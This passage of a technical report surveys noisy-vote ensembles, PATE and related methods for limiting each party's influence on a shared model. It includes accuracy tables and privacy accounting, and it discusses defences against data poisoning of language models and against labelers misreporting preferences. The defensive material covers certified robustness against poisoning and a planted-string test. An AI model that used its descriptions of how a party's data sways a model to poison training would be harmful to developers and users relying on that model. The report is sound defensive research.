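2. Each labeler judges *n* pairs of responses chosen in advance, and the chance of picking a response rises with its reward according to a standard formula. A liar answers as if they had different weights.
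3. The developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others.

The last assumption matters most. If each feature can range independently from −1 to 1, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its combined weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative. Each feature is then a separate choice between two options, and majority voting is strategyproof for such choices. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most labelers' weights are positive. For example, if three labelers' weights for brevity are 2, 1 and −2, both the average and the median favour short responses. If the third labeler reports −10, the average becomes negative, but the median is still 1. However, features often conflict. For example, a response can't be very short and also discuss every side of an issue in detail.

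The method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a labeler's answers are most probable.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their answers.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the labeler reported. More data makes the region smaller.
3. Consider every way of picking one set of weights from each region, and take the median of each feature's weights separately.
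4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With probability at least 1 − η, the most that labeler *i* can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Giving each labeler four times as many comparisons therefore halves the limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how badly labeler *i*'s comparisons cover the range of possible policies. If every pair differs only in length, the answers contain no information about sourcing, and $\kappa_i$ is very large. The developer chooses the pairs, so a labeler can't affect this factor by lying.

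In the proof, the constant *C* contains the factor $2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, where *R* is the largest possible reward. The factor grows with *R* because a labeler with very strong preferences answers almost every question the same way and reveals little about the exact weights. It is about 5 for *R* = 1 and 150 for *R* = 5. With *R* = 5, ten features, 100 labelers, η = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons each, the formula gives about 6.6 before we include $\kappa_i$ and the rest of the constant. No lie could gain more than 10 anyway, so the guarantee would mean little. With *R* = 1, the formula gives about 0.22 before the same terms are included, and no lie could gain more than 2.

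The lies that still benefit labelers are fairly harmless. The method would be exactly strategyproof if labelers could report their weights directly, but errors in estimating those weights create an incentive to lie. Someone who slightly prefers short responses may give answers that suggest the opposite, and exaggerating the preference makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that reversing the direction of a preference is never a labeler's best strategy, and that their limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one still holds if labelers exaggerate.

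That limit has two parts. One comes from using the median instead of the average, and the researchers claim that it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. They state the underlying lemma for any distribution of weights without heavy tails, but it holds only when the distribution's average and median coincide, as they do for a symmetric one. If 60% of labelers have a weight of 1 for brevity and 40% have a weight of −3, the average is −0.6 and the median is 1 however many labelers there are. The method would make responses short, although long ones have the higher total value.

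The other part grows in proportion to *k* and shrinks with the square root of *n*. To keep it constant while doubling the number of labelers, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The dependence on *k* may be an artefact of the proof, since the lower limit for any method has no factor of *k*.

### Comparing margins, medians and noise

| Method | What it limits | Who it covers | Where it fails |
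|---|---|---|---|
| Vote margin | Changes to the winning answer | A number of parties that depends on the vote | Close votes; privacy |
| Median | The gain from misreporting | Each party, whatever the others report | Linked questions; privacy |
| Noise | Changes in the probability of any outcome | Each party, whatever the others report | Small groups; large numbers of questions |

A wide vote margin prevents a few parties from changing the answer, but it doesn't keep the parties' information private. If 100 of 101 parties split evenly, anyone who knows their votes can work out the last party's vote from the result. Publishing the certificates makes this worse, because they reveal the approximate margin of every vote, including those that aren't close.

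Plain counting also doesn't limit the gain from lying. In the earlier three-way vote, 480 parties want an opinion, 480 want a summary and 40 want the assistant to decline. If ties go to the opinion, the party that gained about 0.011 from a false vote for the summary with noise gains 0.9 without it.

Even in this tie, the count rules out some outcomes. One party can decide between an opinion and a summary, but 294 parties would have to switch before declining could win. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives an algorithm for calculating this kind of number. Ghitu and Wicker argue that for language models, knowing that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output is often more useful than knowing that the attacker can't change anything.

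A margin certificate, unlike a noise-based guarantee, doesn't weaken as the system answers more questions. If 1,000 questions all split 60–40, a party that switches its vote on every one changes about 19 labels on average with noise at γ = 0.05 and none without it, so a student trained on the noiseless labels would be exactly the same. One close vote breaks this guarantee, and dropping close votes doesn't restore it, because one party can then decide whether a borderline question is dropped.

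Margins also work for small groups. If ten hospitals vote unanimously, the result stays the same even if any four of them switch, but the noise would overturn it 38% of the time. So a consortium may be better off without noise on questions where its members largely agree, if they already trust one another with their data but not with control of the shared model.

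## Experiments with classifiers: the accuracy lost

Researchers have mostly tested noisy-vote ensembles on classifiers, models that pick one answer from a fixed list, such as which digit an image shows. Every test question has a right answer, so the loss in capability is easy to measure. An ensemble can lose accuracy in four ways: each teacher learns from only part of the data, the noise can make a wrong answer win, the system leaves some questions unanswered, and the student learns from a limited number of labels. On easy tasks, the total loss has been one or two percentage points. On a hard one, dividing the data among 16 models lowered accuracy by 34 points before any noise was added.

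### The original results, stage by stage

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on two image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which contains digits from street photographs. They trained 250 teachers for each dataset. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of its teachers was trained on only 240.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data, without noise | 99.18% | 92.80% |
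| Average single teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.18% | 87.79% |
| Student | 98.00% | 90.66% |
| Labels the student received | 100 | 1,000 |
| Student's ε | 2.04 | 8.19 |

Training on less data lowered the average teacher's accuracy by about 15 points on MNIST and 10 on SVHN. Voting recovered much of this loss because the teachers made different mistakes, and the student recovered more. Given the noisy vote's accuracy, about seven of the MNIST student's 100 labels would have been wrong, but the student misclassified only 2% of the test images. It had also learned from unlabelled images, which probably made a few wrong labels less harmful.

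The noise itself seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On average, the leading answer beat the runner-up by more than 150 of the 250 teachers' votes, or 60%. With γ = 0.05, the noise overturns a lead of 150 votes over a given rival only about 0.13% of the time. It changes the result more often when the teachers are divided, but their leading answer is also less reliable then.

Extra labels barely improved accuracy on MNIST but improved it a lot on SVHN. Increasing the MNIST student's labels from 100 to 1,000 raised ε from 2.04 to 8.03 and accuracy to 98.10%, a gain of one correct answer on the 1,000-image test set. On SVHN, a student with 500 labels scored 82.72%, and doubling the labels raised this by eight points.

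Digits may be unusually well suited to this kind of student, because people designed them to look different from one another. Papernot and colleagues therefore also tried two datasets of records, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. On census data, the student predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year with 83% accuracy, compared with 85% for a model without privacy. On hospital records, it predicted whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted within 30 days with 93.94% accuracy, compared with 93.81% for the model without privacy. That is effectively a tie, since the difference is about eight patients out of 6,352. The researchers knew of no standard benchmark for the readmission task, so it is hard to say how difficult it was.

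The researchers also tried to get more out of each label, using SVHN students that learned only from labelled images. Using the teachers to label the images on which the student was least confident raised its accuracy by 4 to 10 points for the same number of labels. Giving the student the teachers' full probabilities instead of the winning answer helped only slightly, and they decided this wasn't worth the extra privacy loss.

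### Many possible answers and unanswered questions

MNIST and SVHN have ten possible answers and fairly clean labels. Papernot, Song and colleagues tested their aggregators on a harder dataset, Glyph, which has 150 printed symbols and 65 million training images drawn from computer fonts. Some symbols are five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images are mislabeled. The researchers trained 5,000 teachers on about 13,000 images each. A single model trained on all the data was 82.2% accurate.

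| Method | Labels | ε | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, every question answered | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% |
| Confident aggregator | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% |
| Interactive aggregator, after a confident first round | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for two of these runs. Its text reports an accuracy of 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for the confident aggregator's student, and about 10,400 answered questions for the interactive run. Whichever figures are correct, the student was about seven to nine percentage points less accurate than the single model, a much larger loss than on the digits.

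The confident aggregator answered about 90% of the 12,000 questions it received. Its threshold in this run was 1,000 votes out of 5,000, so it rejected only the questions with the most divided votes. With the stricter threshold in the first round of the interactive run, it answered about 57%.

Leaving questions unanswered doesn't seem to have hurt the students. In some experiments, students trained on the private labels almost always did better than those trained on the same number of non-private labels, probably because abstention removes the questions on which the teachers are most often wrong. But a very strict threshold also discards good questions. With a threshold of 5,000 votes, even a unanimous vote of 5,000 teachers passes only half the time.

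More labels would probably not have closed the gap on Glyph. A model trained on 200,000 queries, nearly 20 times as many as the best student had, reached only 77% accuracy. Papernot, Song and colleagues suspect the cause is the uneven and mislabelled data, since rare symbols need more queries and teachers tend to disagree about mislabelled images.

On the older datasets, the confident aggregator improved both accuracy and privacy. Using votes from the original 250 teachers, the MNIST student reached 98.5% accuracy at ε = 1.97, and the census student reached 83.7% at ε = 1.90. The SVHN student received three times as many labels as before at a lower ε of 4.96, and its accuracy rose to 91.6%. This reduced the accuracy lost relative to the single model from 2.1 points to 1.2.

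### More teachers, less data for each

Dividing a fixed dataset among more teachers helps only up to a point. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, shows how much accuracy is lost from the smaller shards alone, because it has neither noise nor a student. Their paper reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after a given number of changes to the training data. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions it takes for certified accuracy to fall to 50%.

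| Images | Shards | Images per shard | Average single classifier | Vote | Changes tolerated at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
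| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A classifier trained on only 20 digits is right half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together are right 93% of the time. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. If the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the right digit would get about 1,500 votes and each wrong one about 167. In practice, wrong votes are concentrated on digits that look like the right one, so the vote still fails on some images.

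On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 shards made the ensemble less accurate and lowered the number of changes it could tolerate. With 1,000 shards, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images, so certified accuracy started below 50%. On the traffic signs, going from 50 to 100 shards lowered accuracy by 33 points. Dividing the data further therefore gives a system more protection only while the individual models remain reasonably accurate.

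Most of this loss disappears when every classifier also learns from all the images, without their labels. On the photographs, this raised the accuracy of the vote of 1,000 classifiers from 44.52% to 89.02%. Starting the classifiers from a public model might help less, because the extra images here came from the task's own training data.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested DPA on a much harder task. It used 1.28 million images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One model trained on all the data reached 52.53% accuracy. A vote of three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 35.92%, and a vote of 16 scored 18.29%. Each of the 16 models had about 80,000 images, or only about 80 per category, and scored 10.93% alone.

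The study used smaller models in the larger ensembles, but this probably explains only a small part of the loss, because halving the width of the single model's layers lowered its accuracy by less than two points. The difficulty of the task mattered far more. When the right category only had to be among the system's 100 best guesses, the single model scored 97.03% and the vote of 16 scored 83.17%.

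"Noisy-Vote Ensembles" suggests a rule of thumb for the number of shards, which is the size of the dataset divided by the estimated number of examples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy. If a model needs 10,000 examples and the dataset has a million, the developer can use about 100 shards. The developer can make the estimate with little compute by training one model on small fractions of the data. The rule assumes that an ensemble is only about as accurate as its members. The ImageNet results roughly support this assumption, but the digit results contradict it, so the rule is probably cautious for easy tasks.

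A developer who wants one shard per party can't choose the number of shards freely, so the rule determines how much data each party has to contribute. The losses could also be larger than in these experiments, because real parties' datasets differ from each other more than these shards did.

### When the majority is worse than its members

More data for each teacher does not always remove the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* that PATE is "inconsistent" in general, meaning its error can stay above that of the best available classifier however much data there is.

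An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 999 hospitals each train a model to decide whether a patient needs urgent care, and the models are so simple that each can learn only one of three rules. Patients of types A, B and C each make up 20% of the total, and type D makes up the other 40%.

| | Type A (20%) | Type B (20%) | Type C (20%) | Type D (40%) | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
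| Rule 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| Rule 2 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| Rule 3 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| Majority vote | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |

The three rules are equally accurate, so each hospital's model ends up with one of them more or less at random, and about 333 models follow each rule. For a patient of type A, the 333 models that follow rule 1 are right and the other 666 are wrong. Likewise, only one rule's models are right for types B and C. The vote is therefore right for only 40% of patients, although each model is right for 60%.

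Adding hospitals makes this worse, because the wrong majority grows and becomes more certain to win. The noise would almost never overturn a lead of 333 votes, and both the privacy accounting and the margin certificate would look excellent.

With two possible answers, a majority can be wrong at most about twice as often as its average member, because at least half of the members must be wrong whenever the majority is. The majority can still do very badly when its members are only slightly better than chance. Suppose the members are split equally among 101 rules, 96% of cases are hard, and 51 of the rules are wrong on each hard case, while all are right on the rest. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each rule is right 51.5% of the time and the majority only 4%.

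Liu and colleagues also show when this can't happen. They use the Tsybakov noise condition, which roughly means that few cases are close calls. Under this condition, any classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one must also give nearly the same answers. The hospital example doesn't meet the condition, because its rules are equally accurate but disagree on 40% of patients. Even if each label matches the best classifier's answer with a probability of only 60%, the condition still holds, and teachers with enough data will converge on the best classifier.

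This helps explain why PATE did well on tasks where even the best model makes mistakes. An earlier theoretical limit allowed the student's error to be up to 13 times that of the best classifier, so the limit was uninformative once the best classifier was wrong on more than one case in 26. On the census data, the single model was wrong on 15% of cases, but the student was only 1.3 points worse.

Their results also give a rough price for privacy. When labels are noisy in this limited way, the number of private examples needed to get within α of the best classifier's error is about

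$$\frac{d^{3/2}}{\alpha\,\varepsilon},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the classifiers can be. Ordinary training needs about *d*/α, so the private ensemble needs more data by a factor of about √*d*/ε. With *d* = 100 and ε = 1, that is ten times as much. The formula is better for seeing how the cost grows than for planning a system, since the hidden constants can be large and *d* is enormous for modern neural networks.

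### Noisy votes compared with noisy training

The main alternative to PATE is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which trains a single model on the pooled data. At each step, the developer computes an update from each training example, scales down any update above a fixed size, sums the updates, and adds random noise before changing the model. The size limit prevents a single training example from having an effect like that of the −599 update in the averaging example.

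In 2016 the best DP-SGD result on MNIST was 97% accuracy at ε = 8, and PATE reached 98% at ε = 2.04. This early comparison was tilted towards PATE, because its student had 9,000 public images that DP-SGD did not use and the DP-SGD experiments had started from a weaker model.

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compares noisy training with methods that add noise to the answers instead, and finds that noisy training is more accurate in a wide range of settings. The comparison covers systems that answer users directly, so it doesn't establish whether noisy training is also more accurate than a PATE student, which can learn from public data and then answer any number of questions.

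For harder images, the best available comparison is indirect. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 reached 63.5% accuracy at ε = 1, 67.6% at ε = 2 and 69.2% at ε = 3. DPA's vote of 50 classifiers reached 70.16% on the same dataset without any noise. The experiments used different kinds of model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a vote of 50 with enough noise to protect it would be less accurate than DP-SGD at ε = 3.

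In these experiments, however, DP-SGD protects single images, while an ensemble with one shard per party protects all of a party's data. To give the same protection with DP-SGD, the developer would have to limit each party's combined update and add enough noise to hide it. With only 50 parties, this would probably reduce accuracy much more than the figures above suggest.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested whether a different shape of noise would help PATE. They used a family of distributions in which the probability of a value *x* is proportional to

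$$e^{-|x|^{\beta}/\sigma}.$$

Setting β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. A larger β makes extreme noise rarer, but the developer has to increase σ to keep the same privacy guarantee. The experiment added noise to the votes of the original 250 teachers on 10,000 images each from MNIST and SVHN. At equal privacy, the labels were about equally accurate for every β between 1 and 2.5 and slightly less accurate above that.

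Papernot, Song and colleagues found a consistent advantage for Gaussian noise on Glyph, which is compatible with this result because Gaussian noise helps most when there are many possible answers. They also used data-dependent accounting, which gives a smaller privacy loss when the noise is unlikely to overturn a wide margin, while Rinberg and colleagues calculated the privacy loss from the noise alone. For tasks with few possible answers, a better noise distribution is unlikely to recover much of the lost accuracy.

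Rinberg and colleagues' DP-SGD experiments also show how claimed improvements in private learning can mislead. The previously published accuracy for the same kind of model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 was 60.3%. When they repeated the experiment with a more precise method of accounting for privacy loss, the ordinary algorithm reached 63.5%. Their own version, which could also vary the shape of the noise, reached 63.7%. That is 3.4 points above the published figure, but 3.2 of those points came from the accounting. The other 0.2 can't be due to a better noise shape, because the best setting turned out to be Gaussian noise, which the ordinary algorithm already uses.

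## Experiments with language models: voting on text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an ensemble writes the text, it must vote on every token, and any token in the model's vocabulary could win. GPT-2, used in most of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, compared with 150 possible answers in the Glyph experiments.

A plain noisy vote fails when there are 50,257 possible tokens. Suppose 100 teachers all choose the same next token, and the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20 to every count. The largest of the 50,257 random numbers is typically about 210, so a token that no teacher chose will nearly always win. The developer could restrict the vote to the 200 tokens that a public model rates most likely, and add noise only to their counts. The largest random number would then typically be about 100, so the unanimous choice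 would still lose about half the time. This restriction would also exclude tokens that the teachers have learned to predict but the public model rates as very unlikely.

Text can also have many good continuations. If a user asks for a cat's name and 20 names are equally suitable, 100 teachers will give each name about five votes. The vote then has no clear winner, even though the teachers don't disagree about which names are suitable.

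Finally, every token adds to the privacy loss through composition. PATE's student for handwritten digits needed 100 labels in total, while a single 500-word answer takes more than 600 tokens. Most of the systems below have no student and answer users directly, so the privacy loss keeps growing with use. When the privacy budget runs out, the developer has to switch to a public model.

Most of these experiments measure quality by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text. Lower perplexity is better. For example, a model that gives each actual next token a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30.

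### Mixing the teachers with a public model

A language model gives every token a probability and draws one at random. If the private models' probabilities stay close to those of a public model, the drawn token reveals little about the private data, and the developer doesn't need to add noise.

Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *Submix*, used this idea as follows:

1. Divide the users at random into parts, with all of a user's text in one part.
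2. Split each part into two halves, and fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 on each half, which means continuing its training on that text.
3. For each new token, compare the predictions of the two models from the same part.
4. If they are similar, rely mainly on the private models. If they differ, mix in more of the public model's prediction.

The comparison detects memorised text. If one half contains a patient's phone number, only the model trained on that half will predict the number with confidence, so the system relies more on the public model. For up to 1,024 tokens, SubMix kept nearly 75% of the perplexity improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, with a privacy loss as low as ε = 2.

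This ε isn't directly comparable with the others in this report. It is a Rényi loss under a looser definition that Ginart and colleagues call operational privacy. The definition compares the system with a version that lacks one part of that particular division of the users, and it allows the system to stop early when sensitive questions have used up the budget. The stopping time reveals something about the data, although they argue that this leak is small and can be bounded.

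PMixED (Private Mixing of Ensemble Distributions), by Flemings and colleagues, satisfies ordinary differential privacy. As mentioned earlier, it gives each answer an equal share of a fixed budget, and here each answer is one token. The developer fine-tunes one model on each part of the data. For each token, the system then does the following:

1. Pick a random subset of the models.
2. Mix each one's probabilities with the public model's, using as much of the private model as a fixed limit on their difference allows.
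3. Average the mixtures and draw a token.

For example, if a private model gives "aspirin" a probability of 60% and the public model gives it 2%, a half-and-half mixture gives it 31%. If the limit allows the private model a weight of only a tenth, the mixture gives it 7.8%. The mixtures are all close to the public model and therefore to one another, so removing one hardly changes the average.

Flemings and colleagues tested PMixED with 80 models and ε = 8 for 1,024 tokens. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity of 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public GPT-2 and 25.11 for a model fine-tuned without privacy. It therefore kept about half of the improvement from fine-tuning without privacy. Each model had a 3% chance of joining each vote, so about 9% of the tokens involved no private model.

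PMixED also beat DP-SGD, the noisy training method, by one perplexity point on WikiText-103 and three points on another standard collection, whereas Van der Maaten and Hannun had found noisy training more accurate in most settings. As with the classifiers, the comparison somewhat favors DP-SGD, because its guarantee covered only single samples. But a model trained with DP-SGD can produce text indefinitely with no further privacy loss, while PMixED's guarantee ends after 1,024 tokens. With ε between 2 and 4, PMixED was hardly better than the public model.

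ε = 8 is a very weak limit on influence over the whole text. The probability of a particular text can change by a factor of nearly 3,000 when a party's model joins or leaves. If a party replaces its data instead, ε doubles to 16. The limit on each token is much stricter. By Pinsker's inequality, the budget for one token allows a party's model to change a token's probability by at most a few percentage points.

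### Measuring the privacy loss of each token

PMixED uses the same amount of its privacy budget on every token, even when the private models and the public model give almost the same prediction. When the budget has to cover 100,000 tokens, each token's share is so small that the system behaves just like the public model.

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, tried to fix this with a version called AdaPMixED. For each token, it removes each private model in turn, measures how much the average prediction changes, and uses the largest change to calculate the privacy loss. This is data-dependent accounting, as in PATE, but it uses the models' full probabilities instead of vote counts.

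AdaPMixED also screens out questions that would cause a large privacy loss. It mixes a tiny amount of the private models' predictions into the public model's prediction, adds noise, and measures how far the result is from the public prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the public model chooses the token alone.

The researchers tested the two changes separately on 9,728 tokens of WikiText-103:

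| Method | ε | Perplexity | Tokens screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMixED | 4.399 | 38.07 | 0 |
| PMixED with screening | 4.139 | 38.15 | 716 |
| Data-dependent accounting only | 0.960 | 31.42 | 0 |
| Both (AdaPMixED) | 0.924 | 31.75 | 1,026 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the accounting. It counted less privacy loss, so the researchers could set a much looser limit on how far the private models could move from the public one, which explains the better perplexity. In a larger test, run only once, AdaPMixED predicted 99,840 tokens with ε = 5.248, and its perplexity was nearly 2.5 points better than that of DP-SGD at ε = 8.

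The lower figures have the same drawbacks as PATE's data-dependent ones. The developer can't promise the parties a limit in advance and must protect the figure, for example with smooth sensitivity, before publishing it. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that AdaPMixED, like PATE, doesn't satisfy the formal definition of private prediction.

PATE abstains when the teachers disagree with each other, while AdaPMixED's screening skips a question when the teachers' combined prediction is far from the public model's. If 80 hospitals all know about a new treatment that the public model has never seen, PATE would probably give their answer and AdaPMixED might discard it.

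### Coordinating the teachers' random choices

Mixing with a public model doesn't solve the problem of the 20 cat names in a vote. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary vote counts don't distinguish a word that every teacher finds plausible from one that only a few teachers support. If 100 teachers each give the name "Miso" a probability of 5%, it gets about five votes. In another vote, a patient's surname also gets five votes if five teachers give it a probability of 100% and the other 95 give it zero. Releasing "Miso" would reveal nothing about any one party, because every teacher supports it, but the surname comes from only a few parties' data.

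Hot PATE separates the two by making the teachers' random choices agree whenever possible:

1. Draw one random number for every token, and give the same numbers to all the teachers.
2. Each teacher divides its probability for each token by that token's number.
3. Each teacher votes for the token with the highest result.

The random numbers come from an exponential distribution, so each teacher still chooses each token exactly as often as it would alone. For example, suppose one teacher gives red, blue and green probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 60%, 25% and 15%. If the random numbers are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9, dividing the probabilities by them gives 0.50, 0.75 and 0.22 for the first teacher and 0.60, 0.63 and 0.17 for the second. Blue has the largest result for both teachers, so both vote for it. With new random numbers, they might both vote for red.

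These two teachers agree about 90% of the time, compared with about 41% if they chose independently. If the teachers have identical probabilities, "Miso" in the earlier example now gets all 100 votes about 5% of the time and none otherwise. The surname never gets more than five votes. A threshold of 50 votes would let "Miso" through and block the surname.

The privacy proof hardly changes. For any fixed set of random numbers, a party can still change only its own teacher's vote, so the developer can use the same noise and accounting as in PATE.

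Cohen and colleagues prove that a token supported by only some of the teachers can keep a fair share of its probability if the system chooses at random among the tokens with enough noisy votes, in proportion to their counts, instead of always taking the winner. Their theorem requires support from about 4 × ln(1/δ)/ε teachers, which is about 46 for a single token at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If the system always takes the winner, the theorem requires support from more than 60% of the teachers. The proportional rule is therefore better when each teacher represents a different party, while always taking the winner suits teachers trained on random shards.

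"Noisy-Vote Ensembles: Limiting Each Party's Influence on a Shared AI Model" reports two experiments with Llama models of 8 billion parameters. The teachers in both were copies of one model with different private examples in their prompts, so they needed no extra training. In one experiment, 512 teachers each saw ten instructions from a dataset and had to write a new one. After the opening "What does the word 'ch", no token from independent teachers could pass a threshold above about 17% of the votes. When the teachers coordinated, a wide range of tokens could still pass a threshold of 50%.

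In the other experiment, each of 10,000 prompts listed the numbers that someone on an imaginary planet eats for breakfast. Most of the numbers were the same in every prompt, but each prompt had one private number. The model had to name a breakfast number. When there were 100 shared numbers, no token got more than 3% of the independent votes on average, while in most coordinated votes a token got more than 25%. To pass on 20% of all votes, the independent teachers needed a threshold of 250 or less, compared with 2,000 for the coordinated ones.

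These results are good evidence that coordination preserves variety, but they don't show the quality of text a complete private system would produce. Cohen and colleagues used the vote threshold as a stand-in for privacy loss, reasoning that a higher threshold tolerates more noise. They did not generate long texts under a fixed total ε and compare their quality with that of PMixED's output.

### Adding noise only where models disagree

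*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses similar coordination with a different privacy guarantee. PAC privacy (from "probably approximately correct") limits how much an observer can learn about a secret that the developer drew at random from a known list of possibilities.

The researchers took 2,064 records, of which 2,048 were Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. They formed 128 overlapping subsets, put each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned GPT-2-small on each. The secret is which of the 128 subsets is the "real" one. They assume that an observer already has all the records and all the models and lacks only this one fact. For each token, the system does the following:

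1. The public model picks its 200 likeliest tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one of them, using shared random numbers.
3. The system calculates how much the votes differ, giving more weight to the subsets that an observer would by now consider likelier to be the real one.
4. It takes the real model's vote, adds noise in proportion to these differences, and releases the token with the highest total among those that received a vote.

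If all 128 models agree, the token reveals nothing about which model is real, so the system adds no noise. In one test, this happened for 83.4% of tokens. When each model voted by sampling, the noise added in the other cases reduced the share of next tokens predicted correctly only slightly, from 30.68% to 30.57%. One model trained on all the articles scored 31.49% and the public model scored 25.56%, so the system kept about 84% of the benefit of the private data. Even after a million tokens, an observer guessing whether a particular record was in the real subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

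Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then compared their system with their own version of PMixED. They set both so that the observer's guess could be right at most 73.11% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. The table shows how much of each ensemble's advantage over the public model remained after privacy protection. The two PMixED columns differ in how its privacy budget is converted.

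| Tokens released | PAC-private system | PMixED, generous budget | PMixED, strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 37.0% | 23.3% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The test favours the newer system in several ways. PMixED works better with many models, but the researchers used at most 32, compared with 80 in the original experiments, because they had only about 2,000 articles to divide. They also did not test AdaPMixED, which handles long texts much better.

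More importantly, the systems offer different guarantees. Differential privacy holds for any dataset and any observer, and Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani themselves call it the stronger guarantee. PAC privacy assumes that the developer chose the real subset at random, and it protects only the secrecy of that choice.

The researchers tested the system with a planted string. The models did not memorise the string on their own, even in a test that repeated it up to 4,096 times in the training data. They therefore forced every model whose subset contained the string to vote for it. With a strict privacy setting, the system released the string's token about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained the string. The output did not reveal whether the string was in the real subset, but it could reveal the string itself.

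The system is poorly suited to limiting a party's influence. By the paper's formula, a strict setting of 2⁻¹⁶ per token makes the noise more than 20 times as large as a vote. If 127 models then vote for one token and a single model votes for another, each token has about a 50% chance of release, so the one dissenting model has about as much effect as the other 127. This did little harm to accuracy on Wikipedia articles, because when the models disagreed and at least one was right, the majority was right only 52% of the time, but it would be a serious flaw in a system meant to follow the majority.

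The paper also describes a problem with measuring privacy in generated text. GPT-2 tends to fall into loops when it always picks the most likely token. Once the text repeats itself, the models all vote for the same token, and the measured privacy loss falls. A system that writes badly can therefore appear to protect privacy well. Sampling with shared random numbers removed the repetition without weakening the privacy guarantee.

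The ensemble of 128 models generated about 33 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor, five times slower than a single model. The processor could run the models together because each was a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the same GPT-2. An ensemble of large models would need far more memory, although adapters would still use much less than 128 complete models.

### How far the results apply to current models

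The small version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. Even the Llama models in the Hot PATE experiments are small by current standards.

It is unclear whether larger models would make private voting easier. Falling back on the public model hurts predictions less when that model is better, and teachers that start from it will probably agree more often. But a better public model also gains less from ordinary text. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles helped a lot. A current model was almost certainly trained on them. The remaining value of private data would be in facts that the public model lacks, but PMixED and AdaPMixED restrict the teachers most where they differ from the public model.

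Noisy training has produced somewhat larger language models. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, entirely with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. The model's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole parties, and Google compared its quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

### Separate experts that owners can remove

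Some data owners may care less about privacy in the strict sense than about keeping their data on their own computers and being able to withdraw it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo* for this purpose. It has up to 37 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as GPT-2-small.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model in which a component called a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Normally, the developer trains all the experts and the router together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains an expert separately:

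1. The developer trains a model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner makes a second copy of the public model's expert and trains it on private data, while keeping the rest of the model fixed.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router which tokens suit the new expert.
4. The developer joins all the experts and lists into one model, without any further training.

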